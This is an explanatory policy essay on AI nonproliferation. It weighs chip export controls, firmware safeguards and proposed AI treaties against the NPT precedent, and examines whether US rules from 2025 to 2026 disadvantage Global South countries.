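# Is "AI nonproliferation" legitimate, or does it discriminate against the Global South?

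## What is AI nonproliferation, and is the nuclear treaty a fair model for it?

AI nonproliferation means policies that limit who can obtain advanced AI chips, model weights or access to the most capable models. The term comes from nuclear policy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from acquiring them. Supporters of AI nonproliferation want to keep the means of mass killing away from terrorists and hostile governments. Critics say it lets a few rich states decide who may own a technology that everyone will need. Many of these critics are in the Global South, a political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific that often disagree with one another.

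Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. A model is "open-weight" if its developer lets anyone download them. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments usually restrict access to any of these through export controls, laws that require government permission before a good, technology or service goes to certain foreign places or people. Chips suit such controls better than weights, which are only files, because chips are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones.

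### The plan in "Superintelligence Strategy"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for AI nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, at the time. They expect the great powers to deter each other from racing to superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They propose nonproliferation to deal with actors whom such threats would not deter.

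Proponents of AI nonproliferation would let a technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, but limit it if it favours attackers and the harm can grow to catastrophic scale. They count AI that can help engineer a pathogen or break into a power grid as favouring attackers, because a virus spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure and because utilities often run software that nobody has patched for years.

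Their first safeguard is compute security, which means states should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller of high-end chips would apply for a licence identifying the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Companies with a clean record might earn exemptions if they reported every resale or relocation. Officers would visit data centres to check the chips on site against the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would run between visits. Inspectors would also supervise the scrapping of old chips to prevent covert resale.

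Firmware, the code closest to the hardware, would reinforce this. A chip can exchange signals with several known landmarks and use the delays to estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. If it is in the wrong country, it could switch off or limit its functions. It might also need a new cryptographic signature from its supplier at regular intervals and stop working without one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to remotely disabling a stolen iPhone. Another setting would restrict a chip to connecting with chips on an approved list, which makes it harder to assemble a large cluster unnoticed.

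Information security means protecting model weights and the research ideas behind them. Companies should be able to keep out well-funded terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, but Hendrycks and colleagues think that shutting out the most capable states would take years and drive away the foreign researchers US companies depend on. Internationally, governments would agree to prohibit the release of weights for any model that matches an expert virologist, because nobody can recall published weights and users can remove the model's safeguards.

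AI security covers models that people reach through a company's servers. Developers would train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and check who their customers are, so that a verified virologist could get help that an anonymous account could not. Governments would test these safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer using liability rather than licensing to make companies keep improving the safeguards.

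### Rogue actors and ordinary importers

Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation targets "rogue actors", which they define as "terrorist groups and small pariah states". They give no criteria for calling a state a pariah, and they name no court or council to which it could appeal. They want chips to go to "legitimate actors for legitimate purposes". The only licensing agency they name is the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, so in practice the US government would decide which actors and purposes are legitimate.

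Their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China, which is neither a terrorist group nor a small state. They also list export controls among the tools of economic competitiveness, and they want a strategy in which "the broader Western world remains at the forefront". They state these aims openly, and the aims may be defensible, but keeping a lead over a rival is a different purpose from keeping terrorists from using AI with a virologist's expertise. A country subject to the chip rules cannot tell which purpose its restrictions serve.

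Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects frontier training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, more than any academic group, open-source group or start-up could afford. No known terrorist group could afford them either. Limits on large chip purchases therefore restrict almost only governments and big companies. A terrorist is much more likely to misuse a model that someone else has trained, and the main protections against that are securing model weights and checking customers. Chip controls also offer some protection, because a stolen model needs hardware to run, though far less than it took to train.

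For an importing country, the firmware matters more than the licence, which only determines whether chips arrive. A chip that needs periodic authorisation gives the supplier, and any government that can instruct the supplier, continuing power over equipment the buyer has paid for and installed, perhaps in a hospital system or a tax office. A diplomatic quarrel or a clerical error over an expired permission could shut it down. Location checks accurate only to tens of kilometres cannot distinguish Kinshasa from Brazzaville, the capitals of two different countries, which face each other across a river. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the limits of these tools against smugglers but propose no way for honest owners to appeal. Belfield's list of possible chip features includes "multiparty control", which could in principle give more than one government a share of control over the chips.

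The conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy* does mention sharing. It suggests that after a period of growth and détente, states might proceed slowly towards superintelligence under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and "negotiated benefit-sharing". It makes no further commitment to sharing, names no country, and gives states outside the great powers no seat, share or veto. Those states appear only as societies whose living standards may rise as AI spreads. Hendrycks and colleagues are much more demanding a few pages earlier, when they discuss automation within a country. They warn that a government could later withhold the wealth it hands out, and suggest giving each citizen a key to a portion of compute so that people hold some power of their own. The same reasoning seems to apply between states, but they do not extend it that far.

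Some opponents reject the premise. Hendrycks and colleagues describe opponents who want no restrictions, on the grounds that AI favours defenders and that chip controls concentrate power. They respond to the first point by arguing that cures can be slow to develop and utilities can leave their systems unpatched. They dismiss the second as not credible from a national security perspective, without a separate reply. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a more practical objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that limits on who holds a technology get harder to enforce as it gets cheaper, and that relying on a few guarded providers leaves the world vulnerable if one provider's safeguards fail. They would put the effort into resilience instead.

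Some evidence supports them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years, so controls would have to cover smaller and smaller buyers to keep restricting the same capability. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation is temporary, and want governments to use the time to harden infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The disagreement is over whether the delay justifies the burden it imposes, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't consider the burden on importing countries.

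### What the NPT promised

The nuclear treaty at least put its exchange in writing. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" or help other states make them. Under Article II, the other members agree not to receive, make or acquire them. Article III requires those members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and bars every member from supplying them with nuclear material or equipment unless it is subject to those inspections. The treaty does not require inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states, though each has voluntarily opened some civilian sites to them.

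In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and members promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge, with regard for the needs of developing areas. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it tested in 1964, but India first tested in 1974 and could now qualify only if the treaty were amended.

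Developing countries had asked for a more balanced treaty. In 1965 eight non-aligned states, including India, sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution calling for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. India judged that the finished treaty did not meet this standard and never signed it. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and soon afterwards foreign minister, gave the complaint its lasting name in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He argued that if nuclear weapons make five states secure, nobody has shown why they should make India a danger. Members had extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, so the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states looked permanent.

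The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing states, makes a different complaint, from inside the treaty. Its members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and want what they were promised in return. They object under Article IV that exporting states have formed groups outside the treaty that withhold technology, especially for enriching uranium, from members in good standing. They also object under Article VI that the five nuclear-weapon states are keeping and modernising their arsenals. The five can reply that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But most of that reduction happened decades ago, and New START, the last treaty capping US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

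Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, one of those exporters' clubs, had required importers without recognised weapons status to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. In September 2008, at Washington's urging, the group waived this requirement for India, which kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. In return, India separated its civilian reactors from its military ones, opened the civilian ones to inspection and repeated its pledge not to test. Even so, the waiver discriminated in favour of India, the country that had protested loudest against discrimination, by giving it the trade that other states had to renounce the bomb to get. Pakistan sought similar treatment and did not get it.

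The case for the treaty is still strong. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that a US president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty; Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their soil and joined too. Scher and colleagues note that observers generally credit the NPT with keeping the number down, though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons outside it. It is hard to know how much of this the treaty achieved, since alliances, cost and domestic politics also held states back. But its 191 parties ratified it by their own legal procedures, and they gained security as well as access to reactors, because a state without the bomb is safer when its neighbours don't have one either. Limiting the spread of AI that could help design a pandemic would offer similar protection,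 especially to countries with weak health systems, where a pandemic would probably do the most harm.

States that have joined the treaty still disagree about how to run it. The review conference in New York in spring 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, Iran, just as other regional issues had prevented agreement in 2015 and 2022. The head of the Russian delegation, in an interview with Chernenko (2026), in *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*, blamed the actions of Israel and the United States, though Russia, as one of the five armed states, has its own reasons to do so. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation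 and peaceful uses. The old grievances about inequality were present at the conference, but on Goodman's account the dispute over Iran was enough to prevent agreement.

### Where the comparison breaks

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the NPT "united powers to keep fissile material out of terrorists' hands". This description is loose, because the treaty never uses the word "terrorist" and mainly restricts states. Separate measures target terrorism more directly, such as the 1980 convention on protecting nuclear material and Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004. The NPT does help, since inspectors who account for nuclear material make theft harder, and the treaty's ban on transferring nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever" covers armed groups. But a plan modelled on the NPT would also sort states into categories, and so would raise the same dispute over how to sort them.

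AI nonproliferation lacks the consent that underlies the nuclear treaty. Controls on AI chips so far rest on national law, chiefly that of the United States, which can tighten or loosen them without asking the countries affected. No text promises those countries anything in return or binds the exporter to restraint.

The supply chain may be part of the reason. Many states in the 1960s could have found uranium and, with time, built a bomb, so the nuclear powers needed their signatures and had to offer something in return. AI has far fewer suppliers. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three companies. The key firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and a restriction needs the active help of only these few.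 Belfield counts this as an advantage, and it does make enforcement easier, but it also means that a regime can work without the agreement of anyone it restricts. Buyers cannot escape a restriction by stockpiling, because new generations of chips replace old ones too quickly.

Compute also has far more uses than fissile material, which makes bombs, electricity, medical isotopes and a few other things. Compute goes into translation, drug discovery, banking, farming advice, weapons and nearly everything else, and the same chip can serve all of them in a week. Denying a country compute therefore harms its ordinary economy far more than denying it enrichment technology. One counter-argument is that a narrow control leaves almost all computing alone, since Belfield and co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips are fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. This is only partly reassuring,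 because those few chips are the ones that matter for training frontier AI and running it on a large scale.

Belfield also answers three standard objections to an AI version of the IAEA. Critics have said that governments do not agree on the danger. He replies that tests of new models will provide evidence about it, though he concedes that scientists have reached no consensus on the risks of coming models. Critics have also said that software is intangible, and he replies that training takes huge, visible data centres. That reply does not cover finished models, which people can copy onto a disk and take elsewhere. The third objection is that the IAEA itself has failed, but Belfield replies that it is a success according to most assessments.

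### Two treaties on the nuclear pattern

Belfield's proposal for the missing treaty is a Secure Chips Agreement, which he calls an NPT for AI. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier training and monitor compliance. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research, access and benefit sharing. Members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to countries that the agency's monitoring showed to be compliant. A country that stayed outside the system or broke its rules would not receive those chips until it complied. Smaller-scale and non-AI computing would mostly stay unrestricted.

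This improves on the nuclear treaty in one respect, because a country's status would depend on conduct its government can change, whereas the NPT fixed it by a date in the past. But Belfield thinks the likelier version of the agency is a body of US allies without China, in which case the countries judging compliance would also be the sellers and their allies. He admits that critics may see, as they do in the NPT, "an unfair divide" between those who may hold a dangerous capability and those who may not, and he expects large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent the arrangement. His defence is that export controls already exist and will continue, and that an agreement would at least offer a way out of them. This shows that the agreement would be better for excluded countries than their present position, but leaves open whether it would be fair.

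The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, goes much further because it aims at a halt. Parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some leading models used in 2025, and would monitor runs above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

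Non-members would face a presumption of denial for AI chips and the machines that make them. They could still rent computing power inside member states, under monitoring, though the commentary allows for cutting that off too. If credible evidence showed that any state, member or not, was working towards superintelligence, parties could respond with sanctions, then cyber operations, seizure of chips or, as a last resort, military strikes. To leave, a member would have to give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters. Under the NPT, a member can leave on three months' notice without dismantling anything.

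Power within the agreement would be just as unequal. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto over the technical body. The council could amend the text by its own consensus, while other parties could only make recommendations. A member that wanted to import chipmaking equipment would need both powers' approval. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and the need to act fast. But their draft would require more of powerful states than the NPT ever has. The training ban would bind American and Chinese companies from the start, with inspectors in their data centres, and those companies would give up the most because they run the largest projects.

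### Four tests of legitimacy

The long dispute over the NPT suggests four tests for any scheme that restricts AI. The first is consent, which depends on whether the restricted countries helped write the rules, accepted them by their own procedures, and can leave without facing force. A country's signature is weaker evidence of consent when refusing to sign means losing access to something that every economy needs.

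The criteria for access must also be public, achievable, and applied equally to all governments, whatever their value as allies. The 2008 exemption for India is the precedent to avoid, and the term "responsible state" does not yet meet this standard.

Compensation means that countries that give something up get something specific in return, which the provider cannot withdraw at will. The complaint by Non-Aligned countries about Article IV shows that a general promise of exchange guarantees little when the suppliers decide what to exchange.

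Under the last test, states and companies that keep the most capable systems should accept limits and inspections themselves, with deadlines and some consequence for missing them. Article VI of the nuclear treaty does not set deadlines or consequences.

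## Which countries have US controls favoured, and which have they held back?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Framework, sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden presidency, it is the closest the US government has come to open criteria for who may buy AI chips.

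Eighteen allies had preferential access to chips. Twelve were in Europe, according to Export Compliance Daily: the UK, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, could expect a refusal in nearly every case. All other countries, well over a hundred, could buy chips up to a cap.

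No country in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South or Southeast Asia made the top tier. Switzerland, Israel and 17 members of the European Union, including Poland, were also left out, so the division was not simply between rich and poor countries.

The Framework also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models. The law firm Perkins Coie explained in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* that the Framework also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

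### What the cap meant for India

The Bureau measured the cap in total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *The Parting Blow* that each middle-tier country would get its own allocation, which was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100, then the standard chip for training large models, scores about 15,800, so India could have imported about 50,000 of them over three years. Elon Musk's xAI installed twice that number at a single site in Memphis in 2024. Luxembourg, also in the middle tier, had the same cap as India, which works out to one chip for every 13 people in Luxembourg and one for every 29,000 in India.

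The exemptions made the cap looser than it looked. An Indian university could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of the national allocation. An Indian company that passed US security checks could acquire up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027. An approved American cloud company could place up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing in India. The cap would also double if the Indian government aligned its technology controls with those of the US. India's national AI programme had lined up fewer than 19,000 chips at the time, so the cap would not have limited it at first. India could have had plenty of chips, but most of the ways to get large numbers of them required American officials to vet the buyer or an American company to own the hardware.

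Middle-tier governments objected at once. The European Commission complained that the rule divided EU members and argued that selling chips to all of them was in America's interest. Poland's government also protested. Microsoft warned that customers in countries such as India, Indonesia and Switzerland would look for other suppliers if they couldn't count on supplies.

### What the companies wanted

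Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, called the Framework misguided and said it would slow growth worldwide without making the United States safer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported it. In April 2025 Anthropic asked for the limit on unlicensed orders to be lowered from 1,700 chips, because smugglers could split purchases to stay under it. It also wanted middle-tier countries with secure data centres to get more chips through agreements between governments.

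Anthropic's position follows from an argument its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed an "entente" in which democracies would secure the chip supply chain, build powerful AI first and deny adversaries the means to catch up. They would then offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in exchange for supporting the coalition. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he added that China would need millions of chips to match the leading US models, and that well-enforced controls could stop it from getting them. At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

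Unlike *Superintelligence Strategy*, the entente offers something to countries without frontier AI. But to benefit, those countries would have to take a side, which many developing countries have spent decades avoiding. The coalition could also withdraw the offer.

Chip controls help Anthropic commercially because they slow Chinese developers whose cheap open-weight models compete with Claude. But in September 2025 it also stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, which an executive told the *Financial Times* would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. It has been more flexible about investors. In a leaked July 2025 memo, Amodei told staff that the company would seek money from Gulf states even though this would probably enrich dictators, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined its next funding round.

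OpenAI uses similar language to argue for selling more widely. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that the world must choose between democratic and authoritarian AI. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to keep the three tiers of US export controls but open the top one to any country that committed to "democratic AI principles". In May it launched OpenAI for Countries, which helps governments build data centres and offers their citizens a localised ChatGPT. In return, partner countries invest in OpenAI's US infrastructure. OpenAI thus gains customers, computing power and capital from the policy it recommends. Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, while India, Brazil and Indonesia, three of the world's largest democracies, had been in the middle tier.

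Nvidia has mainly argued that customers who are refused American chips will buy Chinese ones, so controls build up its Chinese rival, Huawei. This may be true over a decade, but the short-run evidence was against it. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. That December, US prosecutors announced a smuggling case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, in which one company and its owner had pleaded guilty. Nvidia loses sales whenever officials take diversion seriously, so its assurances deserve as much caution as Anthropic's warnings about China.

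### From tiers to deals

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the Framework's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind them, so the caps never restricted anyone. One reason the Bureau gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

President Trump replaced them with a policy of promoting exports. In an executive order of July 2025, he told the Commerce Department to help sell the "American AI stack" abroad, in packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications that groups of US companies would supply with help from federal lenders. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, offered the stack to all countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". Neither document set a quota, but a country that buys the whole package depends on US suppliers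 at every level, and its government has to negotiate with Washington individually.

The Gulf monarchies show what such a negotiation could bring. In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than twice its annual output. In May it agreed to tighten its rules against diversion and to match its own new data centres with investment in American ones. A preliminary agreement would let it import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times as many as the Framework would have allowed it over three years, before exemptions. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to US companies operating there. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion, later raised to almost $1 trillion, and Nvidia agreed to supply its state-backed company Humain with 18,000 chips as a first instalment.

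Deliveries were slower than the announcements. Washington licensed Microsoft's shipments to the UAE first, and did not allow G42 and Humain to buy Nvidia's newest chips until November 2025. Each could then buy up to 35,000, subject to security and reporting conditions. Few governments could make a comparable offer. The UAE's pledge is more than ten times Kenya's annual GDP. US officials had worried for years about G42's links with Chinese companies, but the risk that chips would be diverted did not rule out a large deal for a buyer with enough to offer.

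China itself gained some access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100. Trump had already said the US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese access to such chips is like proliferation.

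### Eighteen days in June

Until 2026 Washington had mostly restricted hardware. On 12 June that year, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including those inside the United States, could use its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, link the order to reports of the models' hacking ability: Anthropic had announced that a preview of its best model found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

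Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it announced that it would switch both models off for all customers, as DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026). On 26 June the department exempted some of Anthropic's partners, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

The order treated Britain and Japan, both in the Framework's top tier, the same as Kenya and every other foreign country. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, whatever its alliances. This complicates the view that US controls are only a barrier against the Global South. It is no more reassuring for developing countries,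 though, because a government with less influence in Washington can hardly expect notice if the closest allies received none.

The order also departed from a long-standing legal position. The Bureau had held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, provided they could not download it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An importing country that had read the published rules would have had little reason to expect the letter. Anthropic, which had argued for controls on other companies' chips, found that the government could also stop sales of Anthropic's products overnight.

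### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau had applied its remote-access position to chips as well as software. In a 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, it said that export law did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

After the May 2025 rescission, some Chinese companies' foreign branches also bought chips directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that companies with Chinese headquarters needed a licence wherever they operated. An industry source quoted in The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to such buyers by then. This is only one person's estimate, but it suggests that far more chips passed through a gap in US policy than through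 any known smuggling ring.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, extended US controls to rented computing power. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that operators must add up the computing power they supply across linked sites, so they cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between them. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

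The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. All five countries belong to the Group of 77, the main caucus of developing countries at the United Nations. The Commerce Secretary may add more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that governments which "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export law.

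For much of the Global South, though, the same rule is less restrictive than the Framework. It formally abolishes the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries, which cover the arms-embargoed states and much of the Middle East and Central Asia. India and Kenya are in none of these groups.

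| Destination | Diffusion Framework (never enforced) | Rules from 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France, Japan | Preferential access | No licence based on destination |
| India, Kenya | Cap of about 50,000 H100s over three years, with exemptions | No licence based on destination |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | Same cap | Licence needed; large approvals by negotiation |
| The five named countries | Same cap | Licence needed, except for US-headquartered companies |
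| China | Refusal in nearly every case | Licence needed; case-by-case review for some chips |

### Diversion and the evidence for it

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it named the five countries because of the risk of diversion, meaning that chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a forbidden one. It describes this risk as "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" in a later passage. Those are different standards, and a government that wants to get off the list would need to know which one applies.

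The evidence is best for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. Indonesian officials raided its local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks without the chips that should have been in them. This is consistent with diversion but doesn't show where the chips went.

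There is less evidence in Thailand's case. Baker Botts, in *Post Recission Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy*, attributed the closer US scrutiny of Malaysia and Thailand in 2025 to surging chip shipments and heavy investment in data centres. Both are also to be expected in countries with growing data-centre industries.

The case for controls is weakest for Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the rule never explains why Brazil is included, and suggests the reason may be a project under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data centre. If so, requiring licences for the whole country is a broad response to a worry about one company with a Chinese parent using chips openly there.

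Timing may also have played a part. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a Commerce Department under pressure after accounts that it had ignored smuggling. It also says that the president was about to meet Xi Jinping, and that the president often threatens China over technology before such meetings. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the department's own Bureau of Industry and Security, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. This doesn't rule out a real risk of diversion, but it suggests that the five countries were caught in a dispute between Washington and Beijing, and partly in one within Washington.

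### An exemption for American companies

The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, provided the exporter reports the shipment. Amazon can bring chips into Bangkok without a licence, while a Thai company there has to apply for one. A Thai industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expected American providers to face the least disruption, while local operators could face higher costs and delays. Analysts cited in the same article believe some customers may move to American providers to be surer of getting the latest chips. The industry source may well have a stake in the matter, but the rule itself clearly gives American companies an advantage.

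The security argument for the exemption is that US prosecutors can reach Amazon's executives and assets much more easily than those of a shell company in Johor, and that Amazon has far more to lose from a smuggling scandal. The control on renting to Chinese customers also applies to American operators. But the exemption depends on a company's nationality, so a Thai operator with spotless records needs a licence that an American one with poor records doesn't. A shorter procedure for any operator that passed an inspection would address the same risk, and the Framework's approved-company scheme had offered something similar.

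### How the five governments responded

None of the governments that commented in the first days openly challenged the United States' right to impose the rule. Singapore called itself "a trusted international business hub", Ang reports, and began talks with US officials about the details. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the effects. Malaysia's trade ministry had announced three days before the rule that it was checking with customs whether chips had been re-exported and, if so, whether legally. Brazil's official reaction is harder to trace.

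Thailand was the most relaxed. Its vice-minister for commerce told CNBC that the government was prepared and did not want the country to become a transshipment hub. The central bank expected limited effects if Thai businesses could meet the US requirements, according to Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026). The commerce ministry stressed that the rule was not a ban and that only 0.7 per cent of Thailand's chip imports came from the United States, as Bangkokbiznews, a Thai business news site, reported on 18 November 2026. That figure probably understates Thailand's exposure to the rule, because Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan and the United States claims legal authority over chips made abroad with American technology. A server shipped from Taipei to Bangkok can therefore need an American licence without appearing in Thailand's statistics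 as a US import.

Mild statements from the five governments are weak evidence of agreement, since all five need licences from the department they would be criticising. They also had no chance to comment beforehand, because the department issued the measure as an interim final rule, which let it skip the usual notice, as Johnson explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). They can send comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

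## Who in the Global South objects, and what do they want instead?

Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand reacted mildly when Washington singled them out in November 2026. All five had backed a blunter statement on 6 November 2024, when they voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a Chinese resolution that criticises "undue and increasing restrictions on exports", especially to developing countries.

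The resolution makes one of three complaints that speeches often combine. The complaints are that exporters deny developing countries technology, that a few rich countries write the rules on AI without them, and that those rules put rich countries' fears first. Each needs its own remedy, since a country could gain access to chips without gaining a say over the rules, or the reverse.

### Technology denied

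The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) doesn't mention AI, and much of its wording is older than any control on AI chips. The Non-Aligned Movement has complained for decades of "undue restrictions" on exports of nuclear and chemical technology. Like the resolution, it has long held that the best answer to proliferation is "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements". If that principle were applied to AI, controls that one government writes alone would violate it, but a treaty that limited everybody would not.

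The committee adopted the text by 102 votes to 53, with 25 abstentions. Forty-eight of Africa's 54 states voted for it and none voted against. The United States, Japan, South Korea and all 27 members of the European Union opposed it. Not all developing countries supported it. Argentina and three small Pacific states with close ties to Washington voted no, and Mexico, Chile and the Philippines abstained. The paragraph about export restrictions, which was voted on separately, received 87 votes in favor. Brazil, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates abstained on it, though they voted for the resolution as a whole. The full Assembly adopted the first version in 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. China has gained supporters since then, but the number of votes against has not changed.

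China is the most vocal in alleging that countries are being denied AI technology. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", and China has called US export controls an attempt to keep "technological hegemony", according to the briefing *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned a Shanghai conference of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a new international body, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

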